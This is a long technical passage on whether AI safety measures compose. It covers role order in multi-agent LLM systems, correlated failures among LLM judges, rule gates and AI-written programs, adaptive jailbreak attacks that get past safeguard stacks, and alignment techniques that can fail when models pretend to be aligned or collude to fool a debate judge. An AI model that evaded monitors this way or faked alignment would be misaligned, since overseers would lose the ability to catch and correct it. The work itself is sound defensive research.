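The test used 5,760 invented credit applications, which covered every combination of a fixed set of names, ages, visa statuses, incomes, credit scores and loan sizes. One language model played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. In the sequential arrangement, each role saw the application and all earlier opinions, and the last role made the decision. In the parallel arrangement, the four roles answered separately and an LLM judge combined their answers. The model, the instructions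 for each role and the applications were the same in both arrangements, so only the arrangement could explain a systematic difference between their decisions.

The order of the roles had a large effect on the share of applications that the system approved:

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
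| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision, which could explain some of the difference. But approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first, so who spoke first seems to have mattered more than who made the final decision.

The second problem was that early judgements spread. With the small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the roles agreed about 90% of the time, and later roles corrected about 20% of errors. With the large models, the roles agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later roles corrected less than 0.1% of errors. Changing the order of the roles changed the large models' approval rates by more than 21 percentage points, which is good evidence that later roles followed earlier ones. Four copies of one model may also agree because they reach the same answer independently, but in that case the order would have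 made almost no difference.

Small differences in wording could also change the outcome. When an earlier role described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers treated the phrase as a warning, and denials were 23% higher than when the same data was described neutrally.

The third problem was that the parallel arrangement made the system useless to a lender. The small model approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The system looked fair across demographic groups because it accepted nearly everyone. In the sequential arrangement, the same model had at least approved a smaller share of applicants with low scores (73%) than with high scores (88%).

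Bajaj and colleagues argue that more capable models make these problems worse. Their results support this only for the spread of early judgements. The range of approval rates across orders shrank from 59 percentage points with the small model to about 22 with the large ones. The loss of function disappeared in the parallel arrangement, where the large Llama model approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Changing the model within the same arrangement changed the outcome, so the quality of the components matters too. All the models are now old, and the applications were artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

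The experiment shows that testing each role on applications alone would miss a serious problem, but a better component test could reveal some of it. Engineers could give the risk manager the same application with different earlier opinions and measure how often its decision changes. The tendency to defer is a property of the component, but engineers will find it only if the test includes other agents' messages.

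### Why the theorem does not rule out contracts

Spera concludes that engineers who check components separately and then combine them have no formal guarantee that the system is safe. This is true if each check shows only that the component is safe by itself. But a contract also states what conditions the component's surroundings must meet.

In the accounts example, the first agent's contract could guarantee that the agent's ability to change bank details will never lead to f, on the assumption that no other component can pay suppliers. When the company adds the second agent, that assumption becomes false and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem is compatible with the rule for combining contracts, because the rule doesn't allow engineers to ignore a broken assumption. Engineers would discover the problem by comparing the contracts, before either agent moves any money.

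Spera's own method also works from descriptions of components. If the lists of capabilities and rules are complete, one can compute the closure without running the combined system. Spera notes that contracts usually check a fixed system for a chosen property, while the closure covers everything that a growing collection of agents could reach. This makes the closure useful when agents join and leave. But both methods depend on someone having noticed that u₁ and u₂ are dangerous together. If nobody has, the contract will lack the necessary assumption and the closure will not include f.

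The lander accident supports the same conclusion. If the sensor's documentation had stated that it could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, the programmers would have had a reason to discard early readings. The investigators recommended that future projects identify every hardware input to the software and describe its characteristics in the system's requirements, which is close to asking for a contract.

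Component tests are also useful in Leveson's approach. Engineers first derive constraints from the accidents they want to prevent, then decide which components must enforce them. They can then test each component against its constraints, for example by checking that it ignores touchdown signals while a lander is still high in the air. Leveson disagrees with advocates of contracts mostly about where a component's requirements should come from. A specification written without studying the whole system can omit a condition needed to prevent an accident.

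### What tests of the whole system miss

Engineers who cannot list every dangerous interaction might test the assembled system instead. Such a test can expose interactions that nobody predicted, but only if it triggers them. JPL found that nobody had tested Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that one set of tests missed the sensors' false signals because of a wiring error, and that engineers did not repeat the tests after correcting it. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), no test plan at any level, from the software to the whole spacecraft, required a check that brief false signals would do no harm.

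Even a careful test can easily miss rare interactions. If a system causes no harm in 3,000 test runs, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it causes harm in fewer than about one run in a thousand. But if two components interact dangerously once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing this in 3,000 runs is only 26%.

The results also apply only to the version that engineers tested. Suppose a company updates each of its agent's six components once a month, at different times. It will operate 72 versions in a year, and repeating the 3,000 runs for each would take 216,000 runs. Someone, or another component, would also have to decide which runs were harmful. Leveson accepts that engineers must test every software change thoroughly, but says they must also analyse its effect on safety, which is practical only if the original developers recorded their assumptions. Experiments on combined updates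 give further reason to take small changes seriously.

Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test several arrangements of a system before they release it. Four agents in sequence can be arranged in 24 orders, which is manageable, but eight can be arranged in 40,320. To choose which of these to test, developers would need to know which agents defer to others and which capabilities are dangerous in combination.

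## Do safeguards fail independently?

Stacking safeguards reduces risk as much as multiplying their failure rates suggests only if the safeguards fail independently. Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested the same assumption about ordinary software in 1986. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. If three programs fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

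Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with each other. After every program had passed 200 preliminary tests, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

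### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before, which was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. Let a(x) be the probability that one component fails on input x, and b(x) the probability that another component fails on it. Suppose that on any given input the two fail independently. Averaging over all inputs gives:

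P(both fail) = average of a(x)b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%. But if the programs fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1% of those, which is 0.1% of all inputs and ten times the rate from multiplication. This happens even if the two programs have no faults in common.

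The covariance can also be negative. If one component fails mainly on inputs that the other handles easily, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, as Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989. This is the theoretical case for combining different kinds of safeguards, such as fixed rules and a language model.

### Voting among AI-written programs

Coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the specification from the 1986 experiment to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

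Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and took each trio's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The averages exaggerate how much voting helped a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half the total for all 48, and its partners in a trio could usually outvote it. The other 47 averaged 173 failures. The published counts also imply that 18 of the programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A trio fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18. This is true of 31% of trios, and 31% of 419 is almost exactly the reported trio average of 131 failures. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures except those caused by one shared mistake.

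Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different language or agent system often did not prevent this error. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

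Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models, five languages and 224 contest problems. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which is 43% and 44%, respectively, of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Programs were especially likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

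Groups of five programs from one model were nevertheless more reliable than mixed groups (0.94 compared with 0.91), probably because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups. A builder who replaces a strong program with a weaker one to add diversity may therefore lose more reliability than voting restores.

### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Yang measured overlap between safeguards for agents, using 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose. A gate should block 560 of them. The five gates were the rule layer and four LLM judges, namely GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Two pairs illustrate the main result:

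| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such figures into a number of equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent safeguards with equal miss rates that would produce the measured joint rate. If n independent safeguards each miss a share g of harmful actions, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

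n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p₁p₂). The two judges both missed 29 of the 560 harmful actions, a joint rate of 0.052, and g is 0.105:

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The rule layer and the judge both missed 7 actions, a joint rate of 0.0125, and g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119:

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

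The other pairs followed the same pattern. With referrals to a human counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers, less than two independent safeguards. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang later paired a DeepSeek judge with GPT-5.5, and the two together were worth 1.26 layers.

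These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang decided that a pair of rule layer and judge would pass the test for independence if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs passed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. The pair in the table had only 7 joint misses among 560 actions, so its true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

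The 1,119 actions also came from the project that built the rule layer. On 558 risky pieces of shell code from another research team, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Their misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Most of the overlap came from cases that were hard for every gate, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

### When an independent gate adds little

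A gate can fail independently of the others and still add little protection. In the outside collection, which covers areas such as cloud credentials and databases, the rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions. Even if its misses were independent of a judge's, the rule layer would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

The layer count can hide this problem because it compares the joint miss rate with the gates' individual miss rates. Suppose one gate misses 50% of harmful actions and another misses 5%. If their misses overlap completely, the joint miss rate is 5%, but the formula gives 1.6 layers instead of 1. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. In the outside collection, pairings of the rule layer with a judge scored 1.75 to 2.05; complete overlap would have given 1.54 to 1.73.

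The extra rule pack improved the rule layer but not the stack, because nearly all of its new catches were in the outside collection, and each of the four judges had already caught all of those. The new rules covered threats that language models also recognise easily.

To compare possible additions to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible trios of judges, counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the addition caught, and added up the four counts. With referrals counted as misses, the totals were:

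| Addition | Own miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with the extra pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge had similar miss rates, but adding the rule layer gave about four times as much extra protection. A company that chose its next safeguard by miss rate alone would have had no reason to prefer the rule layer.

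### Referrals and an unannounced change of model

GPT-5.5, the judge that often referred harmful actions to a human, looked much more independent than it was. If referrals count as catches, it missed only 1.4%, and its misses correlated at 0.15 to 0.25 with the other judges' misses. If referrals count as misses, it missed 9.8%, and the correlations were at least 0.33. Much of its apparent independence came from relying on a human reviewer, but the experiment did not include one.

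Yang also found that one judge had changed during the test. The requests were for Claude Opus 5, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only the model name recorded with each call showed the switch. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the outside collection but 32% of those in the collection that the developers had used to tune the rules, so a comparison between the two collections would have been partly a comparison between models.

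The original plan was to analyse only the batches from the more common version. That would have discarded half of the harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also analysed the two versions separately. The rule layer's misses were almost uncorrelated with those of either version.

A repeat with fixed model versions gave very different miss rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the earlier run. But pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.2. If this pattern holds elsewhere, knowing that two safeguards work differently may stay useful longer than any measurement of how often each one fails.

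### Three meanings of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested their seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to them. The safeguards protected two language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, that date from 2023, so the success rates say little about current systems. The study is more useful for separating three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Shared vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when an attacker works on each safeguard separately.
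- Shared misses are prompts that both safeguards let through. The formula for the joint miss rate applies to these.
- Residual risk is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

None of these determines the others. An attacker might get the same request past two safeguards with two different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. Shared vulnerability would then be high even though the safeguards had no misses in common.

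To judge whether safeguards share vulnerabilities, Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how repeatable the attacks were. They attacked Vicuna three times without safeguards and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65 for every pair that excluded the guard model, a separate model that was trained to classify harmful text and blocked almost everything. Because repeated attacks on the unprotected model were about as correlated, these figures alone don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

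Much of the agreement arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average correlation between safeguards fell 71%, from 0.59 to 0.17. On Llama 2, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%. For the judges of agent actions, Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted referrals.

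A given joint miss rate makes the stack equally unsafe whether two safeguards share a flaw or some cases are hard for all safeguards, but the remedy depends on the cause. If two safeguards share a flaw, replacing one with a different type should help. If some cases are hard for every available safeguard, the operator needs to detect those cases better or limit what the agent can do.

Shared misses can also be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards' results had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. The guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in the comparison, which quickly exposes safeguards that make no difference.

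Residual risk was higher than the separate tests implied. In separate tests of the six safeguards other than the guard model, 47% of requests got past every one, but 57% got past the six combined. The best of the six let through 65% by itself. All seven together let through 2%, and the guard model alone let through 3%, so the guard model provided nearly all the protection. However, a different kind of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. Other researchers have defeated whole safeguard pipelines.

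The assembled stack also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests implied (83% instead of 60%). Correlation between the safeguards' refusals cannot explain this, because even fully independent refusals would have given only 81%. Of the 100 prompts, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the text that the model receives, so in the stack they can affect the model's answers and the other safeguards' decisions.

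### Agents that share a model

Components may also fail together because the same model runs them. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 retail and finance tasks, including applying a refund policy and checking a payment against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had met its contract. The researchers also used the data to develop a reliability certificate that does not assume that components fail independently.

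The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second agent, which received the first agent's work, used the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B) or a model from another company (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 tasks for each. The table gives the association between the two agents' failures as a log odds ratio, which is 0 when failures are independent and depends less than the overlap does on how often each agent fails.

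| Receiving agent's model | Its failure rate | Both failed, among tasks where either did | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 6.7 |
| Different model, same company | 50.8% | 73.6% | 4.9 |
| Different model, different company | 36.9% | 79.5% | 4.7 |

When the same model filled both roles, the two agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. If one of these agents checked the other's work, it would rarely succeed where the other had failed.

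Using a different model weakened the association between failures, but choosing one from a different company made no reliable further difference. The overlap was lowest with the smaller model from the same company, largely because that model often failed when the other did not.

When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's mistake can make the second fail, so some of the overlap in their failures may not come from shared weaknesses. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two arrangements in which the agents could not see each other's work. Failures still overlapped strongly, and using a different model again reduced the association.

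As in any chain, when both agents must succeed, it helps if they tend to fail on the same tasks. The two agents with the same model both succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% predicted by multiplying their success rates. But sharing a model is a problem when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

The finding about companies is based on only one replacement model of each kind, so it doesn't show that the supplier never matters. However, Yang's judges from different companies also failed together. The replacements differed from Mistral Small in both ability and training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

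The main experiment also used mid-sized models. In a smaller test, the stronger Grok 4.5 went first and handed off to a second agent. Both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. The second agent failed every time Grok did, so the handoff itself could account for the whole effect.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

Different ways of training a model to be safe may also share weaknesses. The seven conditions in Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, models that pretend to be aligned, collusion between models, and training that has dangerous effects in new situations.

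They judge that the three techniques that fit most easily into current training share five of the seven weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings, another on an AI system's ratings, and the third trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three can fail if a model pretends to be aligned or if judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering might miss it. Two debaters could conspire to fool the judge, but representation engineering does not depend on one. The only weakness Dung and Mai assign to both techniques is dangerous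 behaviour in new situations, which also affects four of the other five techniques.

Some of Dung and Mai's verdicts are uncertain. For example, in iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. They write that this technique may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks it as free of both. The table also does not show how often each condition would arise. Two techniques might share a weakness that almost never matters, so one cannot calculate a joint failure rate from the number of weaknesses they share.

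### What would settle it for frontier systems

Safeguards' failures may overlap more as models improve. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. But a better model may also make fewer mistakes, and none of these experiments measured the complete set of safeguards around a frontier model.

The most direct test would be to run all of a developer's safeguards on the same harmful cases and record each result. If the safeguards are good, this takes many cases, because two that each miss 1% of harmful cases would both miss only one in 10,000 if they failed independently.

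Developers could instead collect harmful cases that one safeguard missed and run the other on them. If the second safeguard has a 1% miss rate and fails independently of the first, it should miss about three of 300 such cases. If it missed 30, the joint miss rate would be ten times the product of the two separate rates. Collecting 300 misses from a first safeguard that also misses 1% would take about 30,000 harmful cases, but only the cheaper safeguard would have to check them all. The cases would need to resemble those that arise in use, because safeguards may miss artificial test cases for different reasons.

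Ghanem proposes testing a model that checks another model's work by comparing how often the checker misses the other model's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently. If the checker misses 10% of planted mistakes but 25% of the other model's own, the ratio is 2.5, and a test using only planted mistakes would make the checker look much better than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest pairing models that fail equally often but have different training histories. This would show whether using a different model reduces overlap in failures because of its training or its ability.

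The tests would also have to cover kinds of safeguard that Yang left out, such as human reviewers, classifiers that are not general chat models, and gates that restrict an agent's permissions instead of matching text. Anthropic's testers and its classifier missed some of the same cases, which suggests that human reviewers are not automatically independent.

Finally, the developer should let attackers adapt to the complete stack, since attackers do not pick cases at random. Before the test begins, the developer should publish the joint miss rate predicted by multiplying the components' miss rates, and it should repeat the test after replacing a model. If the measured rate stays close to the prediction, including under attack, multiplying would be reasonable for stacks of that kind. If the measured rate is close to the best single safeguard's miss rate, the other layers add little protection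 against the cases tested.

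## What can be certified from component tests when failures are correlated?

A builder who cannot show that components fail independently can still make a weaker claim about the whole system. How much weaker depends on what the tests measured. Separate tests measure only how often each component fails, while running components on the same cases also measures how often they fail together.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

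The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after two mathematicians, give the widest range that the separate rates allow. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

If each of four steps in a chain succeeds in 95% of runs, the whole chain succeeds in between 80% and 95% of runs. The lower limit comes from the additive bound used for contracts, and the upper limit is the success rate of the weakest step. If the steps fail independently, the chain succeeds in 81% of runs (0.95⁴). Both limits are possible, so the four rates alone cannot narrow the range.

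For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the same reasoning gives:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how their failures are correlated. It is 1% if the failures are independent. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, assessors should use the full 0–10% range unless someone has demonstrated independence.

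Wrongly assuming independence causes much larger errors for redundant safeguards than for a chain of reliable steps. The chain's true failure rate can be 20% when independence predicts 18.5%, while the safeguards' true joint miss rate can be ten times the prediction. The difference grows as components improve. A chain of four steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time fails in at most 0.4% of runs, almost exactly what independence predicts. Two safeguards that each miss 0.1% of cases could both miss the same 0.1%, a thousand times the rate independence predicts.

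Long chains of mediocre steps are harder to certify. The lower bound is still valid, but it is zero, and therefore uninformative, whenever the average reliability of m components is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 75% for four components and 95% for twenty. If twenty steps each fail in 5% of runs, their failures could all fall in different runs, so that every run contains exactly one failure. If the failures were independent, 36% of runs would succeed.

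### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Engineers often try to narrow this wide range by modeling how component failures depend on each other. A standard choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that each task has a hidden difficulty affecting every component and that each component adds its own random variation. Engineers estimate the strength of the shared factor from how often pairs of components succeed together, then use the model to calculate a single figure for how often all of them succeed.

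Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose three components each succeed in 60% of runs, and every pair succeeds together in 46.5%. Under the copula, all three succeed in 39.2% of runs. But another distribution has exactly the same rates for single components and pairs, so data on those rates can't distinguish it from the copula, and in that distribution all three succeed in only 33.0% of runs.

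They simulated 200 data sets of each size from each distribution, fitted the copula, and calculated a lower confidence bound that should have been correct 95% of the time:

| Runs in each data set | Bound correct, data from the copula | Bound correct, data from the other distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

With more data, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the model's estimate stays about six percentage points too high. The margin is sometimes wide enough to cover this error when there is little data, but almost never with 2,000 runs.

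Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the second distribution because it was the worst one that fits, so these percentages don't measure how often fitted models fail in practice. But an estimate can be wrong even when it has a narrow interval from a large sample, the usual evidence that it is good. Running all three components together would have exposed the error.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* varies the dependence between failures instead of fitting it. In its test system, three models read a regulator's web page about a chemical and vote on which hazard statements the page lists. A "beta factor" sets what share of the most reliable model's failures comes from a cause that makes all three fail. Raising this share from 0 to 100% increased the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%.

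That calculation leaves out a worse case, in which the two weaker models fail in the same runs. On chemicals with several hazard statements, these models failed in 10% and 43% of runs. Both would fail in about 4% of runs if their failures were independent, but in 10% if the failures overlapped completely. The beta factor cannot represent such an overlap, because it limits shared failures to the failure rate of the best model, which made no errors in 90 runs. The two weaker models never failed together in the test, but this is only weak evidence that they fail on different chemicals, because all their failures came from four chemicals.

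### Finding the worst case that fits the measurements

In August 2026 Bhardwaj and colleagues published a certificate that neither assumes independence nor fits a model. It gives a lower limit, or floor, on how often all the components succeed:

1. Run the components on the same tasks. Count how often each one succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
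2. Put a confidence interval around each measured rate. To be 95% confident that every interval is correct, divide the permitted 5% error among them. With ten measurements, each interval may be wrong 0.5% of the time.
3. List every possible pattern of success and failure. Four components have 16 patterns.
4. Use a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints, to assign a probability to each pattern. The probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with every interval. Among all the assignments that qualify, the program finds the one in which the components all succeed least often.

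If every interval is correct, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the lowest success rate among the candidates cannot be higher than the true success rate. This holds however the failures are related.

Two agents that ran the same model provide a small example. On 6,000 tasks, the first succeeded 3,634 times, the second 3,771 times, and both together 3,582 times. Let a be the probability that both succeed, b that only the first does, c that only the second does, and d that neither does. The program minimises a subject to:

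- a + b lies in the interval around 60.6%
- a + c lies in the interval around 62.9%
- a lies in the interval around 59.7%
- a + b + c + d = 1, and none of them is negative

The answer is 58.2%. The Fréchet–Hoeffding lower bound calculated from the two separate success rates alone would be about 23%, even without allowing for sampling error.

The program is easy to solve here, because a is one of the measured quantities and the floor is the bottom of its interval. It becomes useful when nobody has run all the components together. Take the three components that each succeed in 60% of runs, with every pair succeeding together in 46.5%. The first and second succeed together in 46.5% of runs, and so do the first and third. Both of these sets of runs fall within the 60% in which the first component succeeds. Their sizes add up to 93%, which exceeds 60% by 33 points, so all three components must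 succeed together in at least 33% of runs. Without the pair measurements, the floor would be zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the certificate on four agents that ran the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The ten success rates for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on this rate. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%.

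Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of tasks. If the 14 measured rates were exactly right, the true figure would lie between 52.7% and 53.4%. A builder who has already run all four agents together can more simply put a confidence limit on the observed 53.3%, which gives a floor of about 50%. The certificate is therefore best suited to systems whose parts have run together only in smaller groups. It still requires joint tests, so it cannot help a builder whose suppliers each report only a single pass rate.

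The same program can find the largest possible joint miss rate of a stack of safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases, and tests show that every pair jointly misses exactly 1%, as expected if their misses were independent. All three could still miss the same 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Testing safeguards in pairs therefore doesn't justify multiplying all three miss rates.

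The number of patterns doubles with each component, so a system with fifty components has too many to certify as a whole. Engineers would have to certify smaller groups and combine the results, which lowers the floor by an amount that Bhardwaj and colleagues haven't worked out. The certificate also assumes that the tasks are independent. When Bhardwaj and colleagues assumed instead that 717 tasks carried only as much information as 478, the floor for the four agents fell by 2.7 percentage points.

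*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses linear programs in a similar way for general risk calculations. *Raven* (2026) covers systems that combine several agent harnesses. Like the three-layer proposal by Bensalem and colleagues, it handles chains by multiplying together each stage's success rate on the inputs that earlier successful stages deliver.

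### Certifying a system while watching it run

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if engineers decide in advance how many tasks to test. A team that checks the results every day and stops when they look good will certify too many bad systems, because even a bad system will sometimes do well by chance.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a method based on betting. Suppose a company wants evidence that its agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the success rate is 80% or less. After each task, it multiplies the stake by:

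1 + λ(y − 0.8)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is 0.625, a success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and a failure halves it. At a success rate of exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The company can check the stake after every task and issue the certificate as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error.

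With this bet, an agent could earn the certificate with 26 successes in a row, and each failure would cancel about six successes. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would need about 80 tasks on average. The size of the bet affects how long certification takes but not the error limit. In simulations of 8,000 agents with a success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.7% ever received a certificate at any of six bet sizes.

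The method uses the outcomes of the whole system, so it doesn't matter how the components' failures are related. The outcomes of successive tasks may also depend on each other, as long as an agent that should fail never has more than an 80% chance of succeeding on the next task, given all the earlier results.

An operator needs a separate monitor to notice when a certified system gets worse, because a certificate issued this way stays in force after later failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed their software 340 consecutive failures after it had certified a system, and it did not withdraw the certificate. This is correct, because the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever issuing a false certificate.

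### Failure rates too low to test

None of these methods makes very low failure rates easy to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

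Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate the trend. They calculated that, for six programs other researchers had studied, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years even if the trend continued.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, run once a second, and vote. If they fail independently, the system's chance of failing in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli's upper limit on that chance is about 1%. To justify the lower figure, engineers would have to show that versions fail together no more often than the system is allowed to fail, which takes as much testing as the redundancy was supposed to save.

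A test record with no coincident failures can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures. Engineers who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

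Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their billion-flight target would take just over a year to test. Many AI safeguards can also be tested quickly, because a company can run a classifier on thousands of machines at once, but the company lacks realistic harmful cases with reliable labels. By the 3/n rule, supporting a joint miss rate of at most one in a million takes about three million such cases without a joint miss. If human labellers mislabel one case in 1,000, their mistakes will far outnumber the misses the test is meant to find.

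A company could plausibly test the agent that pays bills for a miss rate of one in 10,000. A claim of one in 100 million would have to rest on something other than testing, such as a proof about a gate or a physical reason why two safeguards cannot fail together.

Proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that bounds a program's failure rate by reasoning mathematically about some regions of its inputs and sampling the rest. If engineers prove that a gate is correct on 99.9% of the inputs it will receive, they can show that its overall failure rate is below one in a million by running 3,000 tests without a failure on the remaining 0.1%, instead of three million on all inputs. This works for ordinary code, but nobody can yet reason about a large language model in the same way.

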